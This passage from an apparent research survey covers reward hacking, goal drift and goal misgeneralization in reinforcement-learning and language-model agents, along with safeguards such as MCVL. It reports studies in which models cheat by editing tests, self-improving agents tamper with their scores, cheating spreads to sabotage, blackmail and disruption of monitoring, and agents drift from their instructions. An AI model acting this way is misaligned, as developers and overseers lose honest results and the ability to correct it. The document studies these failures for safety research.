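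Van Roy describes a remedy that uses the more realistic model of choice to learn r and V separately from the same comparisons. The agent then maximises only r. This requires separating the two almost perfectly, which Marklund and colleagues think may be too difficult. Designers who want to reward progress by hand can use an older method, potential-based shaping, which gives the agent a bonus for entering a promising state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. The delivery robot would get its bonus once per parcel and nothing for driving on.

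### When the reward is correct but the training is narrow

An agent can also come to pursue a means for its own sake even when its reward function is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent in a maze that earned reward only for opening chests, which required keys. The agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When it was then placed in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display.

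The training mazes did little to teach the agent the difference between pursuing chests and pursuing keys. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the true goal with a proxy goal that also rewards keys. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two goals lead to almost the same behaviour. In a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, the proxy goal leads to long detours.

More varied training can help. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents gathered apples and could pick up shields to protect themselves from monsters. Agents trained only on short episodes collected too many shields in longer ones, but agents whose training episodes were long enough to include times without monsters almost never did.

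Language models can show a similar bias without any training on the task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate small grids. When a grid contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. When two routes were equally short, it chose the one with the key 67% of the time. The prompt had explained what keys and doors do, so the model may have treated the key as a clue about the route rather than as a goal in itself. Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone cannot identify an agent's goal, and they also examine the model's internal activity.

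### Agents that should return to their main goal

Language-model agents usually receive their goals as written instructions, and the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) do not change while the agent works. Only the context changes. This is the text the model reads before each reply, and it contains the instructions and a growing record of what the agent has seen and done.

Arike and colleagues used their stock-trading simulation to test whether such an agent would keep pursuing a temporary goal after it was supposed to stop. The agent's main goal was to minimise the emissions of the companies in its portfolio. First, though, it had to maximise profit until the firm managed $5 billion, which would give the firm access to large environmental investments. After that, the agent was supposed to buy only low-emission shares and sell the others. Nobody told it when the firm had reached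 the threshold, so it had to check with a tool.

The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 simulated quarters, and the longest version averaged about 91,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Arike and colleagues then observed the agent for ten more quarters. They measured drift through action by how much less of its budget the agent put into low-emission shares than an agent that had pursued only the main goal. If the agent put in 60% and the comparison agent put in 80%, the score was 0.2. The researchers measured drift through inaction by how many more high-emission shares the agent still held at the end.

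They tested four models from 2024, with 20 runs for each condition. All four drifted more after longer profit phases, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right shares in all 240 runs and drifted only slightly, through inaction, in the hardest conditions. Inaction was the more common failure. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost entirely the right shares after the profit phase alone but kept more of the wrong ones as that phase grew longer.

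In another test, the agent had one goal throughout but was exposed to pressure to abandon it through news articles and client emails. A stronger instruction to pursue only the assigned goal almost eliminated drift. In the two-phase test, three of the four agents drifted substantially even though they also had strong instructions. Arike and colleagues point out that an agent with one goal can keep pursuing it by repeating its earlier actions, whereas an agent that changes goals has to stop repeating them.

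### Imitation or a changed goal

This suggests an explanation that involves no change of goal. Developers train language models largely to predict how a text continues, and after 32 quarters of buying shares for profit, the most likely continuation is to buy more. Arike and colleagues varied the experiment to look for the cause.

| Change | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the profit phase with one repeated token, at the same length | Much less drift in nearly every case | A long context alone explains little |
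| Replaced the agent's replies in the profit phase with random strings | More drift after more such replies | Agents may copy their record even when it serves no goal |
| Had GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet continue each other's profit phases | GPT-4o mini drifted less and Sonnet drifted more | The record matters, though large differences between the models remained |
| Erased the record after the profit phase but kept the portfolio and instructions | Drift no longer grew with the length of the phase | The growth depends on the record, not on a more complicated portfolio |

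The evidence from random strings and exchanged records is weak because most of the differences and correlations were not statistically significant. Erasing the record is the most informative test. If the agent had adopted profit as a lasting goal, it should have kept pursuing profit after the record was erased, but nothing in the results suggests that it did. The test cannot show whether an agent that still has its record pursues profit as a goal or merely copies earlier purchases, since both would produce the same trades.

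The agents' statements do not settle this either. When Arike and colleagues asked the agents at the end what goal they were following, those that had drifted more were more likely to name profit or a mixture of the two goals. But a model could also infer that answer from its record. One Claude 3.5 Haiku run recalled both phases correctly and still concluded that it was now maximising performance.

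Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a similar effect in a task with no competing goal. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came up. Then they planted wrong answers in the models' record. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free record, but they too became less accurate with more planted errors.

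Models that reasoned at length before each answer did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to try to succeed at the task instead of continuing the text, or that earlier turns may have influenced them less because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context. Removing the earlier turns also reduced the effect in models that answered directly.

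Some failures may come from losing track of progress. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models had to update a written counter at every step. Extra text in the context impaired their updating of the counter far more than their handling of individual items. An agent that has to notice when a phase ends could fail in this way without its goal changing.

### Drift inherited from another agent

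Menon and colleagues repeated the two-phase test on newer models with the goals reversed, so that the agents had to minimise emissions first and then maximise profit. These models consistently recognised when to switch. Most then drifted little, though Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often failed to carry out the new goal fully.

Recovery was harder when a model took over from GPT-4o mini ten quarters after the switch. When the first phase had lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within ten more quarters. Most of the other models spent new money on profitable shares but kept the environmental shares that GPT-4o mini had bought. They apparently applied the current goal only to new decisions.

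Ordinary ambiguity in the instructions may explain part of this. In a related test, Menon and colleagues compared instructions that told the agent to use its whole budget, including the shares it already held, with instructions that left this out. GPT-5 mini struggled to follow the goal fully without the explicit wording but did so consistently when it was included. For most other models, the wording made little difference.

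Menon and colleagues also tested whether a model would be swayed by its own record. After the model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, they changed the original instructions to ask for low emissions and left everything else in place. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, while Sonnet with extended reasoning usually switched. It is unclear whether the models that didn't switch overlooked the new instruction or noticed it and followed their record anyway.

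Models that followed instructions well did not reliably resist drift. Qwen3-235B was among the better models at following its original instructions when a user contradicted them, but it was also among the most prone to drift. The setting also affected how well agents recovered. When they sorted patients in a simulated emergency room, most recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

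### Drift toward values from training

An agent may also drift toward values it acquired in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in random order and a rule to follow throughout. One rule was to write passwords directly into the program to make testing easier. The code included comments with arguments against the rule, sometimes written as a warning from a security reviewer. The researchers also ran versions with the rule and comments reversed, and versions without the comments. They tested three pairs of values on three models, with ten runs per condition.

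GPT-5 mini drifted most. When the rule favoured efficiency and the comments favoured security, it had no violations at first but broke the rule in every run by the ninth task. When the rule favoured the usefulness of data over privacy, GPT-5 mini never broke it without the comments but almost always did with them. Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted toward privacy in that test, and both models rarely drifted in the opposite direction. But comments about losing useful data led Grok Code Fast 1 to stop anonymising personal records.

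The agents obeyed the rule at first, so copying their own earlier actions cannot explain how this drift began. The difference between the two directions suggests that values from training played a part. But we cannot tell from this design why violations then became more common, because hostile comments and the agent's own violations were both filling up the context. Saebo and colleagues acknowledge that they did little causal analysis. The agents also had not turned a means into an end, since security and privacy were never steps toward the goal the rule set. Anyone able to add comments to the code could use an agent's values to make it ignore its instructions.

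### Is this value corruption?

Arike and colleagues' two-phase test comes closest to this case. The agent's purchases in the profit phase were locally justified because its instructions called for them, but the record of those purchases later distorted its choices. In that sense, each purchase was an intervention.

Value corruption also requires a wrong estimate of long-run value, and none of these experiments measured whether the models' estimates were wrong. The newer models that bought the right shares but kept the wrong ones may have understood the goal correctly but acted on only part of it. The distortion also lasts only as long as the misleading record remains in the context, which makes it less durable than the cleaning robot's, or the loss that can build up when an agent repeatedly rewrites itself. But developers may want to keep that record because the agent can also use it to check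 what it has already done, and if they pass it to another model, the drift can continue after the first agent has stopped. Training a model on such records could build the behaviour into its weights, where clearing the context would not remove it.

Clear instructions help, but agents don't always get them. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a study of agents in small and medium-sized businesses, agrees that recent models resist a single attempt to divert them. But it finds that agents drift under sustained pressure when nobody has specified what they should do, and it attributes the problem to how businesses deploy agents rather than to the models' abilities.

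Another approach is to have a second system monitor the agent as it works. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a steering agent that detects and corrects drift during the task. A check at the end may find drift only after the agent has wasted much of its effort. Drift is difficult to catch earlier because it builds up through actions that each look plausible at the time.

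## Language-model agents that can edit their own tests and scores

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a programming task and earns reward if its code passes a set of tests. If the model can edit the test files, it can earn the reward by solving the task or by interfering with the tests. The observed reward is the same either way, although the developers intended to reward only real solutions.

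In an early demonstration, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a language model on tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. In well under 1% of trials, the model then rewrote the code that calculated its reward, something its training had never included. Attempts to cheat on coding tasks are now common. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that nearly every frontier model it tested tried to cheat on many different problems, even though the environment was hardened against cheating. Some models could recognise that they were in a benchmark and still cheated.

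### How a few bad examples become a habit

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task simple enough to measure both rewards exactly. The model has to combine some numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 2, 5 and 14. It gets one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and it can change both. An attempt counts as cheating if the test passes but the original puzzle remains unsolved.

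When eight models went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle, even though they could have cheated throughout.

Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues used solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer. Following common practice, they kept the solutions that passed the test, including about 190 that cheated, or 1.2% of the 15,599 examples. After this fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but by the end it cheated in 96% of attempts. Llama 3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero.

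The training method helps explain how such a small share can grow. It compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of attempts, always successfully, and solves the problem in 20% of the others. The average reward is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.208

A cheating attempt scores 0.792 above this average, while honest attempts average 0.008 below it. Training therefore makes cheating more likely. Once the agent cheats on every attempt, every score is 1 and equals the average, so the updates stop, as they did for the cleaning robot.

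But the method can reinforce cheating only if the model tries it, which may be why six of the eight models stayed honest without the contaminated examples. More contamination had a stronger effect. Llama 3.2-3B cheated in fewer than 20% of attempts after training on the original examples, but in about 80% when Khalifa and colleagues used a smaller set of 2,000 and raised the share of cheating examples to 5%.

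The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the check. A smaller model that had discovered cheating without examples instead changed the puzzle to fit an answer it could reach. Some models abandoned correct solutions they could previously find, and the cheating carried over to other coding tasks.

### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests may also behave badly elsewhere, as MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told models about several ways to cheat, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents, then trained them on some of Anthropic's own coding tasks, where these methods worked. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models that learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious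 people, sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims.

The most reliable remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested was changing the training prompt, a method called inoculation prompting. When the prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the models still learned to cheat, but they did not develop the wider misconduct. One explanation is that a model that cheats against its developers' wishes also learns to disobey. If the prompt permits cheating, training has no disobedience to reinforce.

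Anthropic's models and training environments are not public, so two groups tried to reproduce the result with open models. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and the prompt described ways to cheat. They scored misconduct from 0 to 1 by averaging ten measures. Eight came from an automated auditor that staged conversations with the model. The other two were how often the model tried to block a new monitoring system, for instance through blackmail, and how often it framed a colleague to expand its own role.

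The models that learned to cheat did so in nearly every attempt, and their misconduct scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 across five training runs. Misconduct rose as models learned to cheat and did not rise in runs where they never learned. Models trained with an inoculation prompt also cheated, but their misconduct scores were about the same as those of models that never learned to cheat.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) had less consistent results at the UK AI Security Institute, which they report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four models and counted a response as misconduct only if it showed clear bad intent. The table gives some of the highest rates they found. The average covers six tests, including the two shown.

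| Model | Source of knowledge about cheating | Average misconduct | Framed a colleague | Disrupted monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |

The two Olmo 7B runs had the same set-up, yet their rates of framing a colleague differed by 26 percentage points. GPT-OSS-120B also learned to cheat when given hints in the prompt, but its misconduct hardly rose. When Golechha and colleagues combined the hints with the documents, the model cheated but its misconduct rate fell. Learning to cheat therefore does not always lead to broader misconduct, even in a large model.

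The two groups also disagree about inoculation. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the training prompt on Olmo 7B and saw no clear benefit. The highest rates on the two tests in the table came from models trained with inoculation prompts. However, Golechha and colleagues ran each version only once, with a penalty for moving far from the original model, and later found that training without this penalty could produce more misconduct. Jose and Stastny ran each condition several times, but on a single model and set of tasks.

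An inoculation prompt works only if the developer controls the prompt during training. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to give the permission in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. Afterwards, the model described cheating favourably and defended this view in debate. But when it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents.

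The same technique could create a new association. After reading documents that linked cheating with judging actions by their consequences, a model that learned to cheat gave more consequence-based answers to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny suggest that models learn in their original training to associate cheating with bad behaviour, and that the documents were too weak to override this link. The model's stated opinion of cheating therefore poorly predicted what it would learn from cheating.

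### Language models in the classic gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments from 2017, gives an agent an observed reward and separately records a hidden score that measures what the designers want. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted these environments to text so that language models could act in them. In one environment, the agent should water tomatoes but can use a bucket to make them all look watered. GPT-5-mini earned an observed reward of 13.3 and a hidden score of 3.4.

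In another environment, a short route crosses a forbidden area. Taking it lowers the agent's observed reward only when a supervisor is present, but lowers the hidden score either way. All four models preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini's observed reward was 28.1 and its hidden score was 13.4.

These models had no training on the tasks, and their prompts did not explain the goals or rewards, so some failures may reflect poor guesses about what the goals were. In a boat race, telling one version of Qwen3 to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48 without being told. Good scores can also be misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well in an environment that tests whether an agent avoids being shut down, but only because it mistook the shutdown tile for an item to collect and walked onto it.

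Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, these models did badly on both the observed reward and the hidden score. In the boat race, the two largest learned to move back and forth over one arrow, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. Completing laps would have earned about 50 on both. In the supervisor environment, the largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25.

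The models were good enough to find a nearby source of reward quickly, and training reinforced collecting it before they had ever completed a lap. Çağatan and Zhao tried scoring individual steps instead of whole attempts, showing the model more of its past moves and rewarding more varied output, but none of these standard remedies worked. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the same result. In a different environment, most of the smaller models learned to end the attempt by walking into water, because a long, unsuccessful search for the goal lost them more points.

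### Does training on reward make an agent seek reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that models trained on reward need not come to want reward. During training, reward changes the agent by strengthening whatever processing led to the reward. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can. The robot's network is processing information about trash and cans at that moment, so the reward strengthens its tendency to notice trash and put it away.

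The robot may later learn that the button causes reward. But it has never earned reward for acting on thoughts about the button, so Turner sees no reason why it would start pressing it. If the robot now pursues clean rooms, it also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and turn the robot into an agent that no longer cleans.

One objection is that training selects agents for high reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim.

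Another objection is that theorems prove some learning algorithms converge to the policy with the highest reward. These theorems assume that the agent tries every action often enough. An agent that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself, so Turner thinks the theorems do not apply.

He calls an agent a "reward optimiser" if it reliably chooses to get reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without getting reward. He does not rule such agents out, but expects reward to be at most a secondary motive. His argument covers methods that adjust the policy directly, but he had not analysed what happens when training starts from a language model.

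Several of the results above fit his account. Six of the eight models in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment never learned to cheat, though cheating would have earned reward. Qwen2.5-7B cheated the way its examples had shown. The boat-racing models repeated the move that training had reinforced and missed more than half of the available reward, whereas a model good at seeking reward would have completed the laps.

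Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested the question more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents with opposite claims. One copy read that the program grading its work rewards a certain coding style and that the developer prefers another. The other copy read the reverse. The grader gap is how much more often the first copy uses the first style than the second copy does. If the first copy uses it 90% of the time and the second 10%, the gap is 80 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap means that the model follows the developer's preference over the grader's.

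The gap tended to grow across versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at successive stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. It stayed near zero when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the developer. The later versions' honesty also depended more on what they had read about the grader. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. The late version was much more likely to keep its promise if it had read that the grader rewards honesty.

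Training a model to cheat can increase this dependence. In a version of GPT-OSS-120B that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, the gap was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. The gap changed far less in a similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to flatter the user, the developer or the grader. On short programming tasks, each model's answers favoured the authority it had learned to flatter.

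Reinforced habits alone do not explain these results, because changing only a model's beliefs about the grader changed what it did. Unlike Turner's robot, language models have read about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins. They can therefore reason about reward early on, and training can reinforce that reasoning when it leads to success. Turner himself describes this as a way for an agent to become a reward optimiser. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI and Apollo Research, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that, as training went on, o3 and newer models reasoned more about how their work was graded or overseen.

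Turner's main claim, that training on reward does not by itself make an agent seek reward, still holds. His expectation that reward would remain a secondary motive looks less secure for language models. But Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses it to achieve something else. Following a grader's taste in coding style is also a much weaker test than taking reward without doing the task. In one of their examples, which comes closer to Turner's definition, a late version of a model was asked for a random odd number, saw stray text indicating that the grader rewarded even ones, and answered 4.

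The difference affects what happens when developers improve the grading. A model that cheats out of habit may continue until new training weakens the habit. A model that follows its grader may stop cheating immediately, but could start again when its inputs suggest nobody is checking. Such a model can also score well on safety tests because it can detect what they reward.

### Agents that rewrite the software around a model

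Cheating can build up even when a model's weights never change. A language-model agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory and runs its tasks. Self-improving agents repeatedly modify this harness, test the new versions and build on those that score well. If the agent can also edit the code that runs the tests or records the scores, a change can raise the score without improving the agent.

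Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for such changes in the published records of five systems. They define harness tampering as a change that breaks a rule that keeps the process sound, such as a rule to keep accurate records, include every required test or stay within permitted files. In one illustration, two lines in a mostly harmless change replace the measured accuracy with a perfect score just before the program saves it.

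The table gives their results. An iteration is one round of changes, and a finding is one suspected case of tampering. The last column counts the findings that the final best agent inherited from its ancestors or introduced in its own changes.

| System | What it modifies | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings in final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Agent designs | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown |
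| HyperAgents | Agents and the process that improves them | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | Coding agents | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | Files for its research tasks | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | Workflows | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

ScientistOne does not rewrite its own harness, but Wang and colleagues included it because its agents can alter the files and settings they work with. The published records of ADAS did not show which version came from which, so the researchers could not trace its ancestry. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), tampering from the first ten iterations was still present in the final agent after runs of 80 to 100 iterations.

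### Why a tampered score protects the tampering

Suppose a self-improving agent solves 50 of 100 test tasks. One new version solves 53. Another still solves 50 but contains an edit that adds 8 points to its recorded score. The system compares 53 with 58 and keeps the tampered version.

The edit now passes to that version's descendants. The table shows three possible changes in the next round.

| Next version | Tasks solved | Recorded score |
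|---|---|---|
| Keeps the edit and improves | 53 | 61 |
| Removes the edit and changes nothing else | 50 | 50 |
| Removes the edit and improves a lot | 57 | 57 |

The last version is the best of the three, but its score is below its parent's 58. Removing the edit lowers the score by 8 points, so a version without it has to solve more than 8 extra tasks in one round to beat its parent's score. The system might also keep a change that makes the agent worse. If a version solved only 46 tasks but added 15 points to its score, its score would be 61, tying the highest in the table.

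In this example, the recorded score is the system's value estimate. The edit is an intervention, keeping it is locally justified, and the resulting gap affects every later choice, so this is value corruption. A larger set of test tasks would not help if the same edit inflated the score on those too. The theorem that a realistic agent avoids harmful self-modification does not apply, because it assumes that the agent judges each successor by its original utility function. Here, a change to the agent also changes the measure used to judge its successors.

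Tampering can also survive without affecting the score. An edit that falsifies a log not used in selection may persist because the version containing it is good for other reasons. Wang and colleagues count both kinds of edit, since their definition does not require an edit to benefit the version that contains it.

Their persistence figures are consistent with each of these explanations. HyperAgents averaged 0.94 findings per iteration, so a final agent descended from five or six modified versions would have about five findings even if tampering had no effect on which versions survived. Showing that selection favoured tampering would require comparing the surviving lines with the discarded ones, or rescoring the versions with tests they could not edit.

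### How reliable the findings are

The findings are judgements by a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. To measure its accuracy, Wang and colleagues had another model insert pairs of edits into real changes from three of the systems. Each pair had a tampering edit and a harmless one that appeared to serve the same purpose at the same place in the code. Luna found 74.9% of the tampering edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones.

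These error rates are per edit, while the audit reports the share of iterations with at least one finding. If an iteration contained ten harmless edits, each with an independent 6.3% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.937¹⁰ ≈ 48%

This probably overstates the problem, because the harmless edits in the test resembled tampering more closely than most ordinary edits do. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted cases, which lowers the count. Systems that make larger changes give the auditor more opportunities for false alarms, so part of the difference between HyperAgents and AFlow could come from how much code each system changes. Wang and colleagues also inspected a sample of Luna's findings by hand.

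They chose Luna mainly for its cost. GPT-5.6 Sol found 86.7% of the planted cases but flagged 9.3% of the harmless edits, and a full test with it cost about $244, compared with $8 for Luna. A small model trained for the audit found 83.4% of the planted cases but flagged 81.2% of the harmless edits, so it is useful only for a first screening.

The auditor was less reliable at explaining what was wrong. Luna correctly identified the affected part of the harness in only 40.2% of the planted cases, counting missed cases as wrong, or in a little over half of the cases it found. Wang and colleagues report that 59% of the findings in HyperAgents concerned the evaluation of results, while 42% of those in ADAS concerned how the agent ran. Because these categories depend on the auditor's explanations, it is less certain that tampering takes different forms in different systems than that it occurs.

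The audit also does not show that the agents meant to cheat. Wang and colleagues left intent out of their definition so that an auditor can decide each case by comparing the code before and after a change. A careless edit that drops failed tasks from a report counts the same as a deliberate one. Intent does matter for predicting the direction of errors, because careless edits should lower scores about as often as they raise them, though selection would still favour the ones that raise them.

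### Cheating that passes between agents

Tampering can also spread beyond the descendants of a single agent. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studied small open models that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. These models led stronger commercial models to cheat too, through shared code, shared memory or written plans. On hard tasks, the cheating could become more severe as work passed from one agent to the next, even after the original cheater had left, because the justifications in the code became more persuasive. This resembles the goal drift that models inherited from another agent's record, but here the misleading record included arguments for continuing to cheat.

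A coordinating agent can help cheating persist without cheating itself. In the experiments, coordinators could favour agents that cheated over those that did not, and choosing among or combining several agents' submissions could leave the cheated ones in the final result.

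## Safeguards tested in training: screening experience and limiting foresight

A false score in an agent's records can affect everything the agent learns later. An agent could prevent this by checking each experience before learning from it. Opryshko and colleagues built such a check, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), for agents that estimate long-run values from stored experience. MCVL applies current-reward optimisation to a very small change, adding one record to the agent's memory.

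### Checking an experience before learning from it

An MCVL agent keeps value estimates and a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action in each state. The agent first trains both on data without reward hacking. After that, it runs a check whenever an observed reward differs from the prediction by at least a small threshold.

The agent makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of updates on its stored experience, but only one copy also trains on the new record. It then simulates both copies for n steps from the same starting states and scores each by

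r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r̂ₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ̂(sₙ, aₙ)

Here r̂ₜ is the predicted reward at step t, and Q̂ is the estimated long-run value of what the copy does at step n. Both predictions come from the agent's present reward model and value estimate, not from anything the copies have just learned. If Ĵ₊ is the average score with the new record and Ĵ₀ the average score without it, the agent keeps the record only if

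Ĵ₊ ≥ Ĵ₀

Otherwise, it discards the record and restarts the episode.

Suppose the cleaning robot had used this check with γ = 0.9 and n = 10. Its reward model, trained before the sensor repair, predicts 1 for cleaning and 0 for idling. The first idle step after the repair gives a reading of 2, which triggers a check. The copy that trains on this reading learns to idle, and the other copy keeps cleaning. Ten steps of cleaning are worth 6.5 and the rest of the future is worth 0.9¹⁰ × 10 = 3.5, so the cleaning copy scores 10. The idling copy earns nothing in ten steps. The current value estimate assumes that the robot will then idle once more and return to cleaning, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so this copy scores 0.9¹⁰ × 9, or about 3.1. The robot therefore discards the reading and goes back to cleaning.

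The check can fail if the scores are inaccurate. If each score is within ε of the copy's true return, measured by the intended reward, the agent rejects any record that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. Even if the agent overrates the worse copy by ε and underrates the better one by ε, the worse copy still scores lower. For the same reason, the agent never rejects a record that would raise the true return by more than 2ε.

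If the simulation is accurate, ε depends on only two errors. Let ε_R be the largest error in the reward model and ε_Q the largest error in the value estimate. The agent is then certain to reject a harmful record if the true loss exceeds

2[(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) · ε_R + γⁿ · ε_Q]

With γ = 0.9, n = 10, ε_R = 0.05 and ε_Q = 1, this is 2[6.51 × 0.05 + 0.349 × 1], or about 1.35. For a robot whose cleaning is worth 10, the check is sure to catch any record that would cause a loss of more than 13.5% of that value. Simulating 30 steps lowers the limit to about 1.04, because less of the score depends on the value estimate. With this reward model, the limit can never fall below 1.

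The bound is pessimistic, since the agent scores both copies in the same way and many of the errors cancel. But nobody can calculate ε_R from the agent's data, because the agent never observes the intended reward. The guarantee also covers only one record at a time. Several accepted records could each reduce value by up to 1.35, much as a self-modifying agent can lose value through a series of seemingly tolerable changes.

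### Seven tasks with a false reward

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four gridworlds and three simulated robot-control tasks. In each, the agent could earn observed reward that did not count towards the intended reward.

| Task | Source of false reward |
|---|---|
| Box Moving | A faulty cell pays 5 per press, but pressing it repeatedly moves a box the wrong way |
| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut costs less when no supervisor is present |
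| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every tomato look watered |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch makes each rock pay 10 instead of costing 1 |
| Reacher, a robot arm | Holding the arm in one small region for 15 steps pays 50 |
| Ant, a four-legged walker | Hard contact with the ground at speed pays a bonus |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | Running fast with the front of the body close to the ground pays a bonus |

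In the gridworlds, the clean starting data came from a version of the task without the false reward. In the robot tasks, random movements were enough, because they almost never triggered the bonus.

Over ten runs per task, the ordinary learning agents pursued the false rewards, while the MCVL agents eventually scored about as well on the intended reward as agents trained on it directly. In the robot tasks, the MCVL agents also did much better than a policy that stopped learning after the initial training, so the check had not stopped them from learning. In a version of Box Moving where the bonus cell did not interfere with moving the box, the MCVL agent kept every record and learned the best policy, which shows that it does not reject a reward just for being unexpected.

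The most informative variation compared the agent's policy before and after a single update, instead of training two copies for longer, and it did not reliably prevent hacking. The cleaning robot example shows why. Under the temporal-difference rule in the original example, the robot's behaviour stays the same for the first 13 updates, so checking one update at a time reveals no problem. The robot starts to idle at the 14th update, but by then its value estimate is higher for idling than for cleaning, and its reward model has also learned from the false readings. MCVL trains its copies long enough to reveal the change in behaviour while the agent's current estimates are still sound.

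Simpler ways of handling surprising rewards also did worse in Box Moving. Agents that discarded every surprising experience lost useful information and did not reach the best policy. Replacing the reward in rejected records with a large penalty was less effective because the penalties stayed in memory and kept the copies from learning to hack during later checks, so those checks had less to detect.

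Opryshko and colleagues also tested a simpler alternative with no check. They froze the reward model after the initial training and let the agent learn from the model's predictions instead of the observed rewards. This did surprisingly well, matching training on the intended reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed badly in Absent Supervisor, where nine of ten runs fell below the worst run trained on the intended reward. It also failed in Tomato Watering, but that comparison was unfair because only MCVL had access to an accurate simulator. Clear evidence that the check itself helps therefore comes mainly from Absent Supervisor.

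An agent can exploit the frozen model's errors. In one Ant run, the predicted return rose far above anything the walker could achieve, while its true performance collapsed.

### What the check misses

MCVL cannot detect an error that the reward model has already learned. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of the *CoastRunners* boat. If the reward model has learned that targets along the course earn points, it will give a high score to a policy that circles through them forever.

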